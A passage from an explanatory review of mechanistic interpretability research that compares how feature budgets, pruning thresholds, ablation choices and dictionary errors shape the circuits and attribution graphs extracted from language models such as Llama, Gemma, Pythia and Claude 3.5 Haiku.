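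If the aim is to reproduce the output, it makes sense to set the fidelity first and let the budget follow. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) states this as a formal problem:

smallest set C such that fidelity(C) ≥ θ

where θ is the lowest acceptable fidelity. Linear interpolation in the faithfulness results of Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of the budgets this would require on IOI.

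| Target faithfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 290 | about 170 |
| 0.75 | about 780 | about 425 |

Llama needs nearly twice as many occurrences as Gemma for the same average faithfulness, so a budget that suits one model may be too small for another. Faithfulness also varies so much between prompts that a researcher who needs a minimum level on every prompt would have to raise K for each one until the restricted model reached it.

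A much smaller set may be enough if people are going to read the result. Chen and colleagues focus on budgets of up to 200 features because they say human comprehension deteriorates at 400 or more, though they didn't test this with readers. More direct evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who made graphs for 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Each graph had only about 40 to 80 features, but 99 of the 100 included features for the intermediate step. A few dozen features can reveal the main steps of a computation even if they are too few to reproduce its output accurately.

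Patel and colleagues also varied the number of features that GPT-5 mini sorted into groups on the 15 published graphs. It formed an average of 7.1 groups from the top 50 features and 8.3 from all of them. Most of the additional features joined existing groups, which suggests that they add detail more than new ideas. But the instructions to the model encouraged this result. It formed its groups from the top 50 features and was told that it should rarely create new ones afterwards.

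### One budget per prompt or one per task?

Chen and colleagues choose a new set of features for each prompt, though a researcher who wants to understand a whole task could choose one set for all its prompts. In Llama, the sets for 2,000 prompts contained about 4,400 different features in total. If every prompt had needed the same features, the total would have been at most 100. On average, each feature was kept on no more than 45 prompts. A small group of features may still appear on almost every prompt, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often each one was kept.

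Prompts for the same task share much more of their circuits when the units are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines a task's circuit as the units that rank in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit. With neurons, it covered 3.9%. Requiring neurons to appear on at least 85% of prompts left the task circuit almost empty.

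The large units recur partly because they are useful for almost everything. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. A shared budget therefore involves a trade-off, since coarse units recur across prompts but reveal little about the task, while fine units are informative but change from prompt to prompt. The study found preliminary evidence that the same trade-off applies to learned features.

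For IOI, some of the variation follows a pattern. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 prompts that combined 15 wordings with two name orders. For every prompt a model answered correctly, they traced the signals that led its attention heads to attend to particular tokens, then grouped the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared.

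None of the three models used the same circuit for every prompt in the task. In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2-2B, they grouped only weakly by either, and the circuits for prompts with the same wording were hardly more alike than those for prompts in general.

Franco and colleagues also explained the difference in GPT-2 small. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is "Kelly", the second name in the pair. Four attention heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose automated description is "second item in parallel pair", and a later head uses this signal to find the name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is "Justin", the first name, so the model relies on more general signals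 about sentence structure instead. A set of features chosen for one name order could therefore miss part of what the model does with the other.

Changing a task slightly can have a similar effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. Overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. Pairs that failed in both directions shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% for pairs that worked in both directions.

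Different circuits can perform the same computation, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. Prompts with rarer words gave larger and visibly different circuits. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of prompt also gave different circuits that did the same job.

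Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct removal confirmed that the rules used different components. But their main results cover connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. They didn't test whether different features inside those components handle different prompts, and Chen and colleagues prune at the level of features.

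Some components also recur across very different prompts for the same task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, 73% of the attention heads it calls lexical task heads were the same for both.

A separate budget for each prompt is therefore the safer choice for explaining a single output, and reusing descriptions keeps the work manageable. A claim about a whole task needs another step, because a feature may be selected for one prompt only by chance. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Franco and colleagues work at a level between the single prompt and the whole task. They group similar prompts into families and study the circuit in each family that is most like the others.

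## What does a small set of features leave out?

Pruning can discard features that carry the structure of a sentence. Even before pruning, a method that ranks active features leaves out inactive features, attention patterns that it holds fixed, and anything the dictionary failed to capture. The pruning settings affect which features remain, and how good those features look depends on the test.

### Features just below the cutoff

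Chen and colleagues describe a feature that both FAP and FAP-Synergy keep at a budget of K = 100 but drop at K = 50. Feature 16331 in layer 4 (L4.16331) responds to a conjunction that joins two noun phrases, most often two names. In "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", it is active on the "and" between the names.

The smaller set leaves out this sign that the two names form a pair, though the output may change little. Chen and colleagues don't report the effect of removing L4.16331 alone, so its contribution is unknown.

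FAP may underrate features like these. If the corrupted prompt changes the names but keeps the grammar, a feature for two joined names probably activates similarly on both prompts and so gets a low score. Keeping more features brings some of these back. Scoring each feature against zero instead of the corrupted prompt would also help, but it would include many other features that the two prompts share.

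Scoring each part separately can also leave gaps in a chain of connected parts. Makou and colleagues compared two methods for finding circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores each connection with gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes each one whose loss barely changes the output of the remaining circuit. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Makou and colleagues point out that the top-scoring connections may not form a working path. FAP ranks feature occurrences in a similar way, although nobody has shown that this problem affects it as much.

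### Inactive features

A feature can matter because it is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features stay inactive, which is part of why the model answers. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it omits these inactive ones. This is a serious gap when investigating why a model made up an answer, because something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features.

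The usual remedy is to compare two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about "Michael Batkin", a name the model can't identify. Researchers then consider every feature that is active on at least one of them. FAP's formula could also score a feature that is active only on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has an activation of 0 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, and each unit lowers the output measure by 0.5. Its score is (0 − 4) × (−0.5) = 2, which could put it near the top of the ranking. But limiting the candidates to features active on the clean prompt would exclude it.

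Contrasting prompts only work if the researcher already suspects what to vary. A more general search would look for inactive features that a single ablation switches on, and there may be many of them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed one feature at a time in five pairs of public TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighboring layers. In 74% to 89% of cases, the set of active features at the next layer changed. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change in activations, measured by squared size. A standard attribution graph holds the active set fixed, so it misses the features that enter.

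Li's remedy, the margin graph, predicts a new score for every feature, active or not, and then picks the top k again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The margin graph predicted activations better, but this didn't improve its predictions of the model's output. Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model on a verb-agreement task and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the true one. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The newly active features accounted for only 8% of the true effect. The test left out the change in the SAE's reconstruction error, which offsets much of the switching at the cutoff in the model.

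Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the TopK rule. In a pair of SAEs without a fixed k, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change in activations. This result comes from a single task on a small model, but it suggests that few of the features an ablation can switch on are like "can't answer".

### Where the model looks, and why

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. Sometimes the attention pattern is the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers B. Anthropic's original graph for this prompt has a direct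 edge from the token "B" to the output "B", which doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C.

Their extension breaks down the attention score, the number that determines, before the softmax, how strongly a head attends from one position (the query) to another (the key). The score depends on the residual stream at both positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

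attention score = Σ (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × strength of the match) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Suppose a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on the tokens of option B and 0 on the other options. If the match between the two features has a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score for B and nothing to the others. All else being equal, the head then attends to B about 20 times as strongly as to each other option, since *e*³ is about 20.

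Kamath and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in a fairly small group of heads. A bias term also made these heads favor correct answers in general, even outside multiple-choice questions. To test the mechanism, they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results support it. They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs that determine where certain heads attend, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

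The extension has drawbacks. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Effects that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, and the graph may describe little beyond the given prompt. The method also explains attention scores, but the final attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. A head may attend to one position partly because something lowered the score of another, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand.

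Another approach is to simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most attention connections had no effect, then built ten attribution graphs. Explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model.

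### What the dictionary fails to capture

Error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary missed, send input to features but receive none, so influence can't be traced back past them. When Haiku refused the malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, features related to refusal were active where its reply begins, but error nodes on the scrambled tokens prevented researchers from tracing what had triggered those features. A list of the 100 most influential features for this prompt might cover the refusal well but leave out how the model recognised the request.

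Scrambled text is an extreme case, because the dictionary's training data contained little like it. But error nodes also limited the analysis of the World War II question. Kamath and colleagues could see that the "correct answer" features drew on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but not how the information from other tokens got there.

Li predicted how a change at one layer would alter the SAE features two layers later, with and without the reconstruction error. Following the change through the whole residual stream gave a prediction error of 0.053. Converting the change into features at the middle layer and back, which drops the reconstruction error, raised the prediction error to 0.884, hardly better than predicting no change.

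Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, and circuits made of neurons avoid it. But even a dictionary with no error on its training text could reproduce the model's activations by a different mechanism from the model's, and then fail on unfamiliar text.

### Different settings, different graphs

Pruning an attribution graph requires choosing thresholds, and different reasonable thresholds give different graphs. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned each graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds and kept only the edges that survived every time. The graphs came from short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

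Across nine pruning settings, two pruned versions of the same graph had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Overlap is the number of edges in both versions divided by the number in either, so two versions of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share only half of their edges. The edges kept under all nine settings still carried 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

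Parekh reports about 40 times fewer agreed edges than edges that at least one setting kept. This ratio depends on which thresholds are compared and is unrelated to the 40-to-1 causal sparsity gap. The only edge counts in the paper that match it come from a test with three settings, where 625 of about 25,000 edges survived all three. Each stricter setting kept a subset of what the looser ones kept, so the agreed edges were just those of the strictest setting. The nine settings avoid this, for example by combining a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges. Their agreed graph differed from every single setting's graph on 42 of the 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts.

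Parekh also tested the agreed nodes by activation patching on 20 prompts, copying their activations from a prompt with a different answer.

| Nodes patched | Average shift in logits towards the other answer |
|---|---|
| Nodes on which the settings agreed | 19.4 |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| All nodes that any setting kept | 34.2 |

The agreed nodes produced 57% of the largest shift, so they clearly matter, but the other 43% depends on nodes that some settings would discard. Agreement is also a rough guide to importance. The number of settings that kept an edge had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the estimated effect of removing it. All the settings prune by influence, so they tend to keep an edge with a high influence score even if the score is wrong.

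Retraining the dictionary, like changing the thresholds, can change the graph. Li trained SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-70M from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one SAE pair's graph from another's features. The match was 85% with all of the second pair's features available, but fell to 47% with only its active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

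### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI heads in 2024 and got scores from below zero to above 100%. They traced the spread to ordinary choices about how to ablate. Scores were higher when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single other prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position.

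The percentage even depended on whether it was calculated from totals or averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the kept heads have 2 and 1.5. Dividing the kept heads' total by the full model's total gives 3.5 / 5, or 70%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 50% and 150%, gives 100%.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include the parts that signal that a name comes next. Under mean ablation over similar prompts, it only has to choose between the names. In two tiny hand-built transformers, three search methods had seemed to miss parts of the known circuit, but all three found it perfectly once the right circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search.

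Later studies have found the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits by replacing the activation of every removed connection with its activation from a corrupted prompt. When tested with mean ablation, the Doc-String circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of zero, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper suggests that the sensitivity grows with the share of the model that the test removes. If so, tests of very small sets are the most sensitive. For example, a budget of 100 occurrences in Llama removes almost 98% of the active set.

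*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how a badly chosen replacement value can make a test useless. Gao and Gao studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They measured a model's preference for the right label as the log-probability of that label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, with rare words as labels, the preference was about 1.14, which makes the right label about three times as likely as the wrong one. They then kept a selected set of attention heads and replaced the output of all the others at the last token.

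| Replacement value for the other heads | Selected heads kept | Random heads kept | No heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Value from a matching prompt | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The selected set had 67 heads in the first test and 79 in the second. When the replacement values were averages from ordinary text, the selected heads looked useless, but so did any other set, because the values were too far from normal for the later layers to process properly. When the values came from a matching prompt, the selected heads kept about 60% of the preference, clearly more than the random heads did.

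A test can also be too lenient. Many circuit studies select individual connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of each component involved. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Some findings hold under different kinds of ablation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four replacement rules: zero, the mean, a random sample and random noise. When they measured each head again after removing the main heads, a backup ranked above another head 94% to 97% of the time under all four rules. When they ablated each head only in the intact model, it did so 60% to 75% of the time.

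Stricter tests exist but are hard to pass. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with their values on other inputs, chosen so that the model's behavior should stay the same if the explanation is right. In the OpenAI study of weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues found that even one part of this test was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They used mean ablation and concede that their circuits are "by no means maximally faithful".

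### The objection to minimal explanations

A set of features can reproduce an output without describing how the model produced it. Some critics think a method that keeps as few parts as possible will return a short list even if the model combines many weak parts. On this view, the correct explanation of a prediction might be that every head in GPT-2 small takes part, and a method that finds no small circuit hasn't necessarily failed.

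Gao and Gao provide some of the best evidence for this objection. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing each of 288 heads separately never changed the preference for the right label by more than 0.12. But removing 24 of them together raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. As a group, these 24 heads suppress the label the model saw most recently. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would have had little reason to keep any of them.

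Another experiment tested whether amplifying a few heads could make up for removing many others. In Qwen3-4B, removing 17 of the 20 main label-copying heads lowered the preference by 0.89. Quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of the loss, and increasing it eightfold made things worse. The 17 heads evidently carried information that the other three lacked.

A larger set can instead make the model's preference for the right answer look too strong. When Gao and Gao kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, the preference was 1.26, higher than in the whole model. Many of the heads they left out reduce that preference, so a full account of the model's behavior has to include them.

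It is also hard to show that a circuit is the smallest one that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can contain a smaller working circuit even if removing any single part makes it fail. This can happen when two features have opposite effects, because removing only one spoils the match with the original output but removing both doesn't. In *Circuit Condensation*, an exhaustive search was possible for seven groups of IOI circuits and found smaller working subsets in five of them.

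However, there is a theoretical reason to expect sparsity. If a layer carries out more computations than it has neurons, the known ways of doing so require that only a few of those computations are in use on any one input. This doesn't establish how few, and several hundred features at once might be few enough.

The more practical reply is that researchers treat a pruned set as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph in which "Texas" comes before "Austin" is a hypothesis about how the model reaches the answer, and it becomes a finding only when someone intervenes to test it. The paper adds that the graph directly explains the replacement model, so it explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it.

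This reply works well for claims about particular steps. If changing "yellow" to "red" inside a few attention heads changes Haiku's answer, the color comparison contributes to that answer, even if many other features do too. The reply works less well for the claim that the other active features don't matter, because intervening on the kept features can't show that. To test it, researchers would also have to disturb the omitted features, in groups and by varying amounts.

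Bushnaq and colleagues did this for components of the weights, and their small circuits failed. They warn that such circuits often look interpretable but misrepresent the computation. Random partial removals weren't a strict enough test either, since circuits selected using only those often seemed unfaithful. To get more robust circuits, they had to search deliberately for damaging combinations of removals.

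If a behavior depends on many parts that each have a weak effect, a ranked list of features is the wrong kind of hypothesis, and testing it more carefully won't fix that. Gao and Gao instead describe each large group of heads by the direction it reads from or writes to in the residual stream, then test whether that direction matters more than random ones.
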